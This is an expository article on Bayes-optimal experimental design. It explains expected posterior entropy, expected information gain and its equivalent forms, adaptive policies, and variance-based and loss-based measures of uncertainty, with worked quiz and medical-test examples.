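# Bayes-Optimal Experimental Design: Choosing Data by Minimising Expected Posterior Uncertainty

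## Experiments, prior beliefs and data-gathering policies

Bayes-optimal experimental design is a statistical method for choosing which data to collect. An experimenter who wants to learn an unknown quantity uses a probability model to calculate how uncertain each possible experiment would leave them on average, then runs the one that would leave them least uncertain. "Experiment" has a wide sense in this literature. The survey *Optimal experimental design* (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024) applies the word to arranging a network of sensors, planning the path of an aircraft that carries instruments, and running a computationally demanding simulation to calibrate a less demanding one.

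Early twentieth-century research on experimental design grew out of agriculture, where Ronald Fisher and his collaborators looked for arrangements of field trials that would make a hypothesis test as sensitive as possible. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, held that the purpose of an experiment is to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision. He measured that gain with entropy, the measure of uncertainty that Claude Shannon had devised for the theory of communication. DeGroot (1962), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Sequential Experiments*, allowed entropy to be replaced with any function that assigns a non-negative number to a state of belief, and recommended choosing the function to suit the use of the knowledge. For decades statisticians could compute such criteria only for simple models. Huan and colleagues credit faster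 computers and better algorithms with making them practical.

Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, list successful applications in psychology, physics, neuroscience, engineering and machine learning, though they judge the overall uptake modest. In drug discovery, Tosh, Tec and colleagues, in *A Bayesian active learning platform for scalable combination drug screens*, describe a system that tests drug combinations in batches, designing each batch to be as informative as possible. In psychology, Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison (2026), in *Active Inference with People*, estimated how much a person knows about a subject from their answers to trivia questions. After each answer, their software revised its estimate and looked for the question with the highest expected information. It ended the quiz once no remaining question was informative enough to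 be worth asking. This cut the number of questions needed by 30–40% compared with a fixed list. They tested the software in simulation and with 200 human participants.

### One quiz question, step by step

A simplified version of that quiz has all the parts of the general method. Suppose a participant is either an expert on the solar system or a novice, and the experimenter wants to find out which. This unknown quantity is the *target*, θ. The experimenter's belief about θ before asking any questions is the *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible values of θ. Here the prior assigns each value a probability of one half.

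The experimenter can ask one of two questions, one of medium difficulty and one hard. The choice of question is the *design*, ξ, the part of the experiment under the experimenter's control. The participant's answer, right or wrong, is the *outcome*, y. To connect the outcome with the target, the experimenter needs a *likelihood*, p(y | θ, ξ), which gives the probability of each outcome for each value of the target under each design. Suppose experts answer the medium question correctly 90% of the time and novices 30% of the time. Experts answer the hard question correctly 20% of the time, and novices never do.

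After the answer comes in, Bayes' rule turns the prior into the *posterior*, the belief that takes the answer into account:

$$p(\theta \mid y, \xi) = \frac{p(y \mid \theta, \xi)\, p(\theta)}{p(y \mid \xi)}, \qquad p(y \mid \xi) = \sum_{\theta} p(y \mid \theta, \xi)\, p(\theta).$$

The denominator is the overall probability of the outcome, with experts and novices weighted by the prior. For a continuous target, an integral replaces the sum. A right answer to the medium question has probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6, so it raises the probability that the participant is an expert to 0.45 / 0.6 = 0.75. A wrong answer has probability 0.4 and lowers the probability that the participant is an expert to 0.05 / 0.4 = 0.125.

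The prior does not depend on the design, since picking a question teaches the experimenter nothing about the participant. The design matters only through the likelihood. Most real models also contain nuisance parameters, which are unknowns that nobody is trying to learn, such as the noise level of an instrument. They affect the calculation, but the experimenter only wants to reduce uncertainty about the target. The target does not have to be a parameter of the model. Rainforth and colleagues mention the location of a function's optimum and the model's future predictions as alternatives.

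### Averaging over the outcome

The experimenter has to choose the question before hearing the answer, so they must consider a separate posterior for each answer the participant might give. The outcome is treated as a random variable because the experimenter does not know it, even if nothing about the participant is random. Rainforth and colleagues point out that if the experimenter could predict the outcome exactly, there would be no need to run the experiment.

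Comparing the questions by their best outcomes would be misleading. A right answer to the hard question proves that the participant is an expert, because only an expert can give one, and no answer to the medium question is as conclusive. But the model predicts a right answer to the hard question only one time in ten. A wrong answer, expected the other nine times, only lowers the probability of expertise from 0.5 to 0.44. A fair comparison weights each possible posterior by the probability of the outcome that leads to it. This requires a number that expresses how uncertain a posterior is.

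### Entropy and variance

For a quantity with a finite number of possible values, the entropy of a belief p is

$$H(p) = -\sum_{\theta} p(\theta)\, \log_2 p(\theta).$$

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit; with natural logarithms it is the nat, and one bit is about 0.693 nats. Certainty has an entropy of zero. Two equally likely possibilities give 1 bit and four give 2 bits. For a 75–25 split the sum is 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.81 bits. Applied to the quiz, the definition gives these values:

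| Question | Answer | Probability of the answer | Probability of "expert" afterwards | Entropy afterwards (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Right | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Medium | Wrong | 0.4 | 0.125 | 0.54 |
| Hard | Right | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hard | Wrong | 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.99 |

The weighted average is 0.70 bits for the medium question and 0.89 bits for the hard one, so the experimenter should ask the medium question. This question also has the larger expected information gain, which is the average drop from the prior's 1 bit.

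A particular answer can still leave the experimenter less certain than before. Suppose the prior probability of expertise were 0.9, which gives an entropy of 0.47 bits. A wrong answer to the medium question would lower the probability to 0.56 and raise the entropy to 0.99 bits. But a wrong answer comes about one time in six under this prior, and the average entropy over both answers is 0.34 bits, so the question is still worth asking.

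For a continuous quantity, such as a length or a rate of growth, an integral over the probability density takes the place of the sum:

$$H(p) = -\int p(\theta)\, \log_2 p(\theta)\, d\theta.$$

If the experimenter knows only that a length lies somewhere in an 8-metre interval, with every position equally likely, the entropy is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A measurement that narrows the interval to 2 metres reduces the entropy to 1 bit. Continuous entropy can be negative (a half-metre interval has an entropy of −1 bit), and it depends on the units. Switching from metres to centimetres adds about 6.6 bits both before and after the measurement, so the reduction is still 2 bits and the ranking of designs does not change. For a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, belief with standard deviation σ, the entropy is ½ log₂(2πeσ²). This is about 2.05 bits when σ is 1, and each halving of σ removes one bit.

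Variance is the other common measure. It is the average squared distance of a quantity from its mean:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[(\theta - \mathbb{E}[\theta])^2\big].$$

The variance is 8²/12, or 5.3 square metres, for the 8-metre interval and 0.33 square metres for the 2-metre interval. Unlike entropy, variance takes account of how far apart the possibilities lie. Suppose the quiz places people on a scale of knowledge from level 1 to level 4. If an experimenter assigns a probability of 1/2 to each of levels 1 and 2, the entropy is 1 bit and the variance is 0.25. If the two levels are instead 1 and 4, the entropy is still 1 bit but the variance is 2.25. Someone for whom large errors are especially harmful has reason to prefer variance, while entropy suits cases where the values are only labels, such as the names of suspects.

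### Histories and policies

Most investigations involve more than one experiment. After t experiments, the *history* h is the full record (ξ₁, y₁), …, (ξₜ, yₜ). The posterior after each experiment becomes the prior for the next, and the experimenter applies Bayes' rule again.

A *static* design fixes every experiment in advance. In an *adaptive* design, later choices depend on earlier outcomes through a *policy* π, a function that takes the history and returns the next design. A static design is a policy whose choices don't depend on the outcomes. The history is a sufficient input for a policy because it determines the posterior once the model is fixed.

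The four-level scale shows how adapting the questions can reduce the remaining uncertainty. Suppose the levels are equally likely, so the prior entropy is 2 bits. There are three questions, of difficulty 2, 3 and 4, and a participant answers one correctly exactly when their level is at least as high as its difficulty. The experimenter may ask two. Any static pair of questions leaves two levels that the answers cannot tell apart. With questions 2 and 3, for example, participants at levels 3 and 4 both give two right answers. Half of all participants are at one of the two indistinguishable levels, and for them 1 bit of entropy remains, so the average is half a bit. An adaptive experimenter asks question 3 first, then question 4 after a right answer or question 2 after a wrong one. This identifies every participant's level, so the remaining entropy is zero.

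Strouwen and Micluṭa-Câmpeanu (2026), in *Deep Adaptive Model-Based Design of Experiments*, compared adaptive and static designs on a harder problem, a simulated bioreactor in which microbes grow on a nutrient fed into the tank. The aim was to estimate two constants that govern how fast the microbes grow at a given nutrient concentration. The design was the feed rate in each of 14 hours, and the outcomes were noisy hourly readings of the concentration. With the adaptive policy, the typical error in the maximum growth rate was 0.0031, against 0.0044 for the better of two static designs, and the error in the other constant was also nearly 30% lower. In 10 of 5,000 runs, however, misleading early readings caused the policy to stop the feed, and the nutrient ran out. Strouwen and Micluṭa-Câmpeanu attribute these failures to insufficient training of the neural network that computed the policy,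 and report that more training removes the fault. The simulated reactor obeyed the same equations used to train the policy, which a real tank would do only approximately.

Static designs still have some practical advantages, since a laboratory can run all the experiments at once and has nothing to compute between them. Huan and colleagues compare the approaches by how they handle coordination and feedback. A static design coordinates the experiments but does not use feedback. The greedy rule uses feedback but does not look ahead, because it treats each experiment as though it were the last. A policy can use feedback and also plan for later experiments.

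### The general problem

Suppose that the experimenter can afford N experiments, and let U be the measure of uncertainty, whether entropy, variance or something else. The problem is to find the policy

$$\pi^* = \arg\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{p(h_N \mid \pi)}\Big[\, U\big(p(\theta \mid h_N)\big) \Big].$$

The expression in the large brackets is the uncertainty of the final posterior, after all N experiments. 𝔼 is the average over the histories that the model predicts under the policy π. This average uncertainty is called the *expected posterior uncertainty*, a term that Feldman uses for a single experiment in *Some Properties of Bayesian Orderings of Experiments*. The "arg min" selects the policy that makes it smallest, π*, which is called the *Bayes-optimal policy*. This policy is optimal under the assumed prior and likelihood, but is not guaranteed to be optimal if they are wrong.

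A computer can evaluate any given policy by following the formula. It first draws a value of θ from the prior. Then it applies the policy to get a design, draws an outcome from the likelihood, and adds both to the history, repeating these steps until it has simulated N experiments. Finally, it computes the posterior and its uncertainty. The average of this uncertainty over many runs approximates the quantity to minimise.

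With N = 1, the policy is a single design, and the formula reduces to the calculation used for the quiz table. With larger N, only the uncertainty left after the last experiment counts. An experiment that yields little information by itself can therefore be worth running if it makes a later one more informative, and the best next design can depend on how many experiments remain, even when the current belief is the same. DeGroot studied this problem and a related one, in which the experimenter fixes an acceptable level of uncertainty and minimises the expected number of experiments needed to reach it. Huan and colleagues use a broader formula that can also include a penalty for each experiment.

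Finding the best policy is much harder than evaluating one. A policy for ten yes-or-no questions specifies a first question, a second question for each of the two possible answers, a third for each of the four possible pairs of answers, and so on, for a total of 1,023 choices. If there are 20 questions to choose from at each point, there are 20 to the power of 1,023 policies. If the outcomes are continuous measurements, the number of possible histories is infinite. Huan and colleagues note that the problem has no analytical solution in general, and that most work on sequential design has relied on some form of the greedy rule.

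## Expected posterior entropy and expected information gain

When entropy is the measure of uncertainty, the expected posterior uncertainty becomes the *expected posterior entropy*. In the quiz, the question that left the least of it also had the larger *expected information gain*, or EIG. Lindley aimed to maximise the gain instead of minimising the entropy left, and most later authors have followed him. For a single experiment with design ξ, the gain is

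$$\mathrm{EIG}(\xi) = H\big(p(\theta)\big) - \mathbb{E}_{p(y \mid \xi)}\Big[ H\big(p(\theta \mid y, \xi)\big) \Big].$$

The first term is the prior entropy, which does not depend on the design ξ. The design that minimises the second term, the expected posterior entropy, therefore also maximises the expected information gain.

Suppose 10% of a doctor's patients have some condition, and a test for it gives the wrong result 10% of the time, whether or not the patient has the condition. The target is whether a patient has the condition, and its prior entropy is 0.469 bits. A positive result has probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Half of that probability comes from patients without the condition, so a positive result only raises the probability of the condition to 0.5. A negative result has probability 0.82 and lowers the probability of the condition to 0.01 / 0.82 = 0.012. The entropy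 is 1 bit after a positive result and 0.095 bits after a negative one. The expected posterior entropy is therefore 0.18 × 1 + 0.82 × 0.095 = 0.258 bits, and the expected information gain is 0.469 − 0.258 = 0.211 bits.

Suppose the doctor could instead use a second test, which never gives a false positive but misses half of all cases. It leaves 0.283 bits of entropy on average, a gain of 0.186 bits, so the first test is better by either measure. The ranking depends on the prior. If 1% of patients had the condition, the second test would gain 0.035 bits and the first 0.025. For this reason, *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets* (2022) treats the gain as a function of both the experiment and the prior.

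### Deriving the other three forms

Three other expressions are equal to the EIG, and each is useful for a different purpose. All of them come from writing both entropies as averages over the joint distribution of target and outcome, p(θ, y | ξ) = p(θ) p(y | θ, ξ). For the prior entropy this is possible because summing the joint distribution over y gives back p(θ):

$$H\big(p(\theta)\big) = -\sum_{\theta, y} p(\theta, y \mid \xi)\, \log_2 p(\theta).$$

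For the expected posterior entropy, the probability of each outcome multiplies the posterior that follows from it, and p(y | ξ) p(θ | y, ξ) is again the joint distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(y \mid \xi)}\Big[ H\big(p(\theta \mid y, \xi)\big) \Big] = -\sum_{\theta, y} p(\theta, y \mid \xi)\, \log_2 p(\theta \mid y, \xi).$$

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

$$\mathrm{EIG}(\xi) = \sum_{\theta, y} p(\theta, y \mid \xi)\, \log_2 \frac{p(\theta \mid y, \xi)}{p(\theta)}.$$

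The logarithm compares a target value's probability before and after the outcome is observed. If a patient has the condition and tests positive, the probability assigned to the truth rises from 0.1 to 0.5, a factor of 5, so the logarithm is 2.32 bits. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) arrives at the same quantity from a rule that scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the truth. The EIG is then the average improvement in the score.

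**Expected Kullback–Leibler divergence.** Collecting the terms of the sum that share an outcome y gives

$$\mathrm{EIG}(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{p(y \mid \xi)}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\theta \mid y, \xi)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big) \Big], \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_{\theta} q(\theta) \log_2 \frac{q(\theta)}{p(\theta)}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise, but it is not a true distance, because swapping the distributions usually changes its value. In the medical test, the divergence of the posterior from the prior is 0.737 bits after a positive result and 0.096 bits after a negative one. Weighting each by the probability of its result gives an expected information gain of 0.18 × 0.737 + 0.82 × 0.096 = 0.211 bits.

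**Mutual information.** Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by p(y | ξ) turns the numerator into the joint distribution:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(\xi) = \sum_{\theta, y} p(\theta, y \mid \xi)\, \log_2 \frac{p(\theta, y \mid \xi)}{p(\theta)\, p(y \mid \xi)}.$$

The expected information gain is the mutual information between the target and the outcome. It is the expected logarithm of the joint probability of the target and the outcome divided by the probability the pair would have if the two were independent.

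| Patient | Result | Actual probability | Probability if unrelated | log₂ of the ratio | Contribution (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the condition | Positive | 0.09 | 0.018 | 2.32 | 0.2090 |
| Has the condition | Negative | 0.01 | 0.082 | −3.04 | −0.0304 |
| Does not have it | Positive | 0.09 | 0.162 | −0.85 | −0.0763 |
| Does not have it | Negative | 0.81 | 0.738 | 0.13 | 0.1088 |

The contributions add up to 0.211 bits. The formula is symmetric in θ and y, so on average the test result gives as much information about the patient's condition as the condition would give about the test result.

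**Entropy of the outcome.** Cancelling p(θ) from the top and bottom of the last fraction leaves p(y | θ, ξ) / p(y | ξ). Splitting the logarithm of that ratio into two terms gives

$$\mathrm{EIG}(\xi) = H\big(p(y \mid \xi)\big) - \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)}\Big[ H\big(p(y \mid \theta, \xi)\big) \Big].$$

The first term is how unpredictable the outcome is now. The second is how unpredictable it would still be if the experimenter knew the target. In the example the result is positive with probability 0.18, which has an entropy of 0.680 bits. Someone who knew the patient's condition would still face a 10% chance of error, or 0.469 bits, and the difference is again 0.211. (The 0.469 here matches the prior entropy only because the error rate and the prior probability are both 10%.)

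This form needs no posterior entropies, which helps when the target is complicated and the outcome is simple. Some active learning methods use it to choose which examples to label. *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* gives a rearranged version. In terms of entropy, the expected posterior entropy equals the prior entropy, plus the average entropy of the outcome given the target, minus the entropy of the outcome. For the medical test, this is 0.469 + 0.469 − 0.680 = 0.258.

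The second term matters because an outcome can be hard to predict for reasons unrelated to the target. A broken test that shows positive or negative with equal probability has one bit of outcome entropy but zero expected information gain. When the second term is the same for every design, for instance because an instrument's random error has the same distribution wherever the experimenter points it, the best design is the one whose outcome is hardest to predict. Huan and colleagues call this strategy maximum entropy sampling.

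The four forms also set limits on the gain. It is never negative, because it is an average of KL divergences, and it is zero exactly when the outcome is independent of the target. *A Bayesian-Geometric Reading of Classical Model-Based Optimal Design* (Tarek, 2026) describes a near-zero case from drug research, in which a scientist wants to learn how fast the body absorbs and eliminates a drug that clears well before 24 hours. A blood sample taken two days after the dose would only confirm that almost nothing is left, whatever the two rates are. *A Practical & Unified Notation for Information-Theoretic Quantities in ML* (Kirsch and Gal, 2021) notes that the gain cannot exceed the prior entropy if the target is discrete. The outcome-entropy form also limits the expected gain from a single yes-or-no result to 1 bit, however much there is to learn.

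### Results that increase uncertainty

The four forms are equal only after averaging over outcomes. For a particular outcome, the drop in entropy and the KL divergence can be very different:

| Result | Probability | Drop in entropy (bits) | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.18 | −0.531 | 0.737 |
| Negative | 0.82 | 0.374 | 0.096 |
| Average | | 0.211 | 0.211 |

A positive result moves the doctor from 90% confidence that the patient is healthy to complete uncertainty, so the reduction in entropy is negative. But the KL divergence is large, because the doctor's belief has changed a great deal. Kirsch and Gal call the reduction in entropy "information gain" and the KL divergence "surprise". *Quantifying the information transmitted in a single stimulus*, a paper on how nerve cells encode what an animal perceives, notes that surprise is the only way to divide the mutual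 information among individual observations without making any share negative.

*A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing* (Benish, 2020) gives an example where a test result leaves the entropy unchanged. A patient has one of four diseases, with probabilities 1/8, 1/2, 1/8 and 1/4. After the test result, the probabilities are 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8. These are the same four numbers in a different order, so the entropy is 1.75 bits before and after. But the most likely disease has changed, and the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior is 0.625 bits.

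DeGroot, in *Changes in Utility as Information*, argued that it is a mistake to call a result uninformative, or to regret having seen it, when it spreads out the posterior. Such a result indicates that the prior was probably concentrated around the wrong value. DeGroot proposed measuring the information in a result by how much better it is, under the new belief, to act on that belief than on the old one. This quantity cannot be negative, since the best action under the new belief is at least as good as any other. If the action is to announce a probability distribution and the payoff is the logarithmic score, the quantity is the KL divergence.

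DeGroot's argument matters for interpreting data already collected, but it doesn't affect the choice of design, which depends only on the average over possible outcomes.

Tarek stresses that the expected gain is non-negative only when the outcomes follow the model's own predictions. Suppose the doctor believes that 10% of patients have the condition, but in this clinic half of them do. Half the tests would then come back positive, instead of the predicted 18%, and the doctor's entropy after the test would average 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.095 = 0.55 bits, more than the 0.469 bits before it. The test would still be useful, because it would move the doctor's mistaken belief towards the truth, but the calculated gain of 0.211 bits would not describe what happens in that clinic.

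### Adding up the gains from several experiments

The *chain rule* is the result that the expected gains of the separate experiments in a run add up to the expected gain of the whole run. To prove it, let hₜ be the history after t experiments, with h₀ the empty history. For any particular history, the entropy at each intermediate stage appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except the first and last terms:

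$$H\big(p(\theta)\big) - H\big(p(\theta \mid h_N)\big) = \sum_{t=1}^{N} \Big[ H\big(p(\theta \mid h_{t-1})\big) - H\big(p(\theta \mid h_t)\big) \Big].$$

Now take the average over histories under a policy π. The left side becomes the EIG of the whole run. On the right, fix the history up to step t − 1, which also fixes the next design ξₜ. The average of the bracket over the next outcome is then, by definition, the EIG of that design with p(θ | hₜ₋₁) as the prior. Therefore

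$$\mathrm{EIG}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{p(h_N \mid \pi)}\left[ \sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathrm{EIG}(\xi_t \mid h_{t-1}) \right].$$

Suppose the doctor always repeats the medical test, and that the errors of the two tests are independent. The expected gain from the first test is 0.211 bits. The expected gain from the second is 0.531 bits if the first was positive, since the doctor is then completely uncertain, but only 0.030 bits if it was negative. The second test therefore gains 0.18 × 0.531 + 0.82 × 0.030 = 0.120 bits on average, and the two tests together gain 0.331 bits. The final posteriors give the same total, since their average entropy is 0.138 bits and 0.469 − 0.138 = 0.331.

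The drops in entropy add up for every individual history, as the proof shows, but Kirsch and Gal prove that the KL divergences generally do not. For example, if the first test is positive and the second negative, the results cancel and the probability of the condition returns to 0.1. The divergences of the two steps are 0.737 and 0.531 bits, but the divergence between the first belief and the last is zero. The divergences add up only when averaged over all histories.

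Benish restores the additivity for single patients by using the final belief to evaluate every step. In his example, a screening test raises the probability of cancer from 0.05 to 0.3, and a more definitive test then lowers it to 0.01. Judged by the final belief, the screening test contributed −0.410 bits and the second test 0.446 bits, for a total of 0.036. The drawback is that a step can again have a negative value. Benish adds that the screening test was not wrong despite its negative value, since it correctly placed the patient in a group in which 30% of people have cancer.

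The chain rule adds the gain of each experiment *given the earlier results*. Adding each experiment's gain on its own usually gives the wrong total. Benish illustrates this with a study of 1,057 patients with a suspected blood clot in a deep vein, of whom 190 were diagnosed with one. On its own, a clinical index based on history and examination provides 0.111 bits, and a blood test provides 0.125. Together they provide 0.197 bits, not 0.236, because the information they provide partly overlaps. The blood test therefore adds only 0.086 bits after the index.

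Two tests can also provide more information together than the sum of their separate gains. Benish constructs a hypothetical pair whose readings tend to rise together in healthy people but move in opposite directions in sick people. The separate gains are 0.281 and 0.083 bits, and the joint gain is 0.424 bits. *Simulation-based optimal Bayesian experimental design for nonlinear systems* (2011) divides ten possible measurements in a model of fuel ignition into five times and five peak values, and reports that the gains from the two groups do not sum to the gain from all ten.

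The experimenter must also update beliefs about every unknown in the model, including nuisance parameters. Suppose an experimenter weighs several objects on a scale with an unknown bias. Early readings give information about the bias as well as the weights, and this affects how much later readings can add. Rainforth and colleagues warn that the gains from each step add up to the total gain only if the experimenter keeps track of such parameters.

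DeGroot proved that this additivity holds for a family of uncertainty measures that includes entropy and variance. He used the proof to correct a statement in the literature, for which he cited Lindley, that only the entropy-based measure has this property.

### Changing the scale of a continuous target

Switching from metres to centimetres, as in the earlier example, adds the same amount to the entropy before and after a measurement. In general, multiplying the target by a positive constant c divides the density of any belief by c and adds log₂ c to its entropy. The prior entropy and the expected posterior entropy of every design therefore shift by the same amount, so the EIG does not change.

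A change of scale can also be uneven, as when a chemist works with the logarithm of a reaction rate instead of the rate itself. Let φ = g(θ) be any smooth one-to-one function of the target, with slope g′(θ). The entropy of a belief about φ is the entropy of the corresponding belief about θ plus the average of log₂ |g′(θ)| under that belief. The size of this correction varies with the outcome. Averaged over all outcomes, however, the posterior gives back the prior, so

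$$\mathbb{E}_{p(y \mid \xi)}\Big[ H\big(p(\varphi \mid y, \xi)\big) \Big] = \mathbb{E}_{p(y \mid \xi)}\Big[ H\big(p(\theta \mid y, \xi)\big) \Big] + \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)}\big[ \log_2 |g'(\theta)| \big].$$

The last term does not depend on the design, so even an uneven change of scale shifts expected posterior entropy by the same constant for every design and leaves the best design unchanged.

Suppose the side of a square plot of land is equally likely to be any length from 0 to 8 metres, and a measurement reveals which 2-metre quarter of that range it is in. Every outcome reduces the entropy of the side length from 3 bits to 1, a drop of 2 bits. For the area, the drop is 4 bits if the side is in the shortest quarter, and 2, 1.25 and 0.75 bits for the next three quarters, which still averages 2 bits. The KL divergence from prior to posterior is 2 bits for every outcome on either scale. Gopalan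 (2015), in *Quantifying the information of the prior and likelihood in parametric Bayesian modeling*, proves that, in general, the divergence for a single data set does not depend on the choice of scale, unlike the drop in entropy.

### Where the equivalence needs care

Minimising expected posterior entropy and maximising EIG give the same design when the prior entropy is fixed and finite. Huan and colleagues assume throughout that the prior does not depend on the design, and Rainforth and colleagues describe this as the usual assumption, but it fails in several ordinary situations.

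Minimising expected posterior entropy and maximising expected information gain can favour different designs when the target changes with the design. Suppose the doctor can test only one of two unrelated patients, one with a 10% chance of having the condition and the other with a 50% chance. If the target is the condition of whichever patient is tested, minimising expected posterior entropy favours the first patient (0.258 bits against 0.469), while maximising the gain favours the second (0.531 bits against 0.211). The rules disagree because the two patients' conditions have different prior entropies. They agree if every design has the same target, here the conditions of both patients. The expected total entropy is then 1.258 bits after testing the first patient and 0.938 after testing the second, so both rules favour the second.

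The choice of target matters even when the two rules agree. Huan and colleagues describe a simulation in which a sensor measures a substance that spreads and drifts from an unknown source. The best place for the sensor differs markedly depending on whether the goal is to locate the source or to predict the concentration at a particular spot later.

**The experiment changes the target.** An inspector wants to know whether the seal on a container is intact, and one of the available tests breaks the seal. If the target is the seal's state after the test, this test leaves a posterior entropy of zero, the lowest possible, but the inspector learns nothing. The information gain is zero because the inspector already knew the test would break the seal. Defining the target as the seal's state before the test removes the conflict between the two criteria.

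The number of experiments may be random, as when the doctor repeats the medical test only after a positive result. The equivalence still holds for the whole run, since a skipped test is equivalent to an experiment with no gain. This strategy leaves an average entropy of 0.162 bits, for a total gain of 0.307 bits. Always testing twice leaves less entropy, 0.138 bits, but it takes two tests instead of an average of 1.18, so it gains 0.166 bits per test compared with 0.260 for the first strategy. Maximising the gain per experiment is therefore a different problem from minimising the entropy left at the end. If patients with the condition are more likely to drop out, then dropping out is evidence about the target and the likelihood has to include it.

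Expected information gain can be infinite when the target is continuous and the measurement has no noise. Suppose a length could be anywhere in an 8-metre range. An instrument whose random error has a standard deviation of 1 centimetre gives about 7.6 bits, and one with an error of 1 millimetre gives about 10.9. Each tenfold improvement adds 3.3 bits, with no upper limit, so a perfect instrument would leave a posterior entropy of minus infinity and give an infinite gain. If someone wants to know the length and weight of a box but can measure only one, and could measure either perfectly, both gains are infinite and cannot be used to choose between the measurements. Including a realistic measurement error in the likelihood solves the problem. So does rounding the target to the precision that matters, since a length to the nearest millimetre has about 8,000 possible values and an entropy of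 about 13 bits, which limits the gain. The gain is also finite when a noise-free outcome has only a few possible values. For example, an exact answer to whether the length is more than 4 metres gives 1 bit.

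## Variance, other measures of uncertainty, and the decision the data will serve

Variance depends on how far apart the possible values are and entropy does not, so the two measures can rank the same questions differently. Suppose the target is 0, 1, 10 or 11, each with probability ¼. The entropy is 2 bits and the variance is 25.25. The experimenter can ask whether the target is at least 10 or whether it is odd. Either answer to either question leaves two equally likely values, and therefore 1 bit of entropy. But asking whether the target is at least 10 leaves two neighbouring numbers, with a variance of 0.25, while asking whether it is odd leaves two numbers that are 10 apart, with a variance of 25.

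Entropy and variance can also rank designs in opposite orders. An answer to the size question that is wrong 10% of the time leaves 1.47 bits of entropy and a variance of 9.25, while a reliable answer to the parity question leaves 1 bit and a variance of 25. Minimising entropy therefore favours the parity question, and minimising variance favours the size question.

Kerrigan, Naesseth and Rainforth (2025), in *A Geometric Approach to Optimal Experimental Design*, trace this behaviour to mutual information being unchanged by any one-to-one relabelling of the target. This is convenient when the choice of scale is arbitrary, but a drawback when it matters how far an estimate is from the truth. They give the example of an investor, who usually cares about the variance of future returns rather than their entropy.

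### Uncertainty as the least achievable expected loss

A choice between measures of uncertainty can start from what the experimenter will do with the data. Let a be an action available after the data arrive, and let the *loss* ℓ(a, θ) be the cost of taking that action when the target is θ. Under a belief p, the best available action has the expected loss

$$H_\ell(p) = \min_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)}\big[\ell(a, \theta)\big].$$

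This quantity is the *generalised entropy* of the belief. If every target value has some action with zero loss, the generalised entropy is zero for someone who knows the target. Someone who is unsure has to choose one action to cover several possible values, and the generalised entropy is their expected loss from the best such action.

Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, derive variance and Shannon entropy from this definition. They credit both results to a 1998 report by the statistician Philip Dawid, *Coherent Measures of Discrepancy, Uncertainty and Dependence*. For variance, the action is a guess at a number and the loss is the squared error:

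$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a - \theta)^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(\theta) + \big(a - \mathbb{E}[\theta]\big)^2.$$

The last term is zero when the guess is the mean, so the least achievable expected loss is the variance. For Shannon entropy, the action is to report a whole probability distribution q, and the loss is −log₂ q(θ), known as the *log loss*:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)}\big[-\log_2 q(\theta)\big] = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q).$$

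The KL divergence is zero only when q = p, so the best report is the belief itself, and its expected loss is the entropy.

Other losses give other measures. For the target with four values, they compare as follows:

| Task | Loss | Before any question | After the size question | After the parity question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report a distribution | Log loss (bits) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Guess the number | Squared error | 25.25 | 0.25 | 25 |
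| Guess the number | Absolute error | 5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Name the exact value | 1 if wrong, 0 if right | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The parity question provides one bit of information but has no value to someone who wants a small absolute error. A guess of 5 is one of the best both before the question and after either answer.

Some of these measures can also be described simply without referring to a decision. *Uncertainty functionals revisited* (Bect and Zhu, 2026) discusses a family of measures defined as the average difference between two values drawn independently from the belief. If the difference is measured as half the squared distance between the values, the average is the variance. If it is 1 when the values differ and 0 when they match, the average is the Gini–Simpson index, 1 − Σ p(θ)², a measure of diversity.

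### Concavity

DeGroot required that, for any experiment, uncertainty should not increase on average. For a target with finitely many values, he proved that a measure U meets this requirement exactly when it is *concave*, which means that for any two beliefs p and q and any weight λ between 0 and 1,

$$U\big(\lambda p + (1-\lambda) q\big) \;\ge\; \lambda\, U(p) + (1-\lambda)\, U(q).$$

Concavity means that a mixture of two beliefs is at least as uncertain as the two beliefs are on average. The prior is a mixture of the possible posteriors, each weighted by the probability of its outcome. By Jensen's inequality, concavity therefore guarantees that the prior is at least as uncertain as the posteriors are on average.

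For the other direction, suppose some p, q and λ break the inequality. Take the mixture λp + (1 − λ)q as the prior, and a yes-or-no experiment that gives "yes" with probability λp(θ) / (λp(θ) + (1 − λ)q(θ)) when the target is θ. By Bayes' rule, "yes" has overall probability λ and leads to the posterior p, while "no" leads to q. This experiment therefore increases uncertainty on average.

The requirement rules out some measures that look reasonable. Suppose a detective gives the main suspect a probability of ½ and divides the other half equally among 64 other people. The entropy is 4 bits, and 2⁴ = 16 is a natural estimate of the effective number of suspects. A perfect test of the main suspect's guilt would leave 1 suspect or 64 with equal probability, an average of 32.5. A detective who minimised the expected effective number of suspects would therefore refuse this test even if it were free.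 Yet the test lowers the expected entropy from 4 bits to 3.

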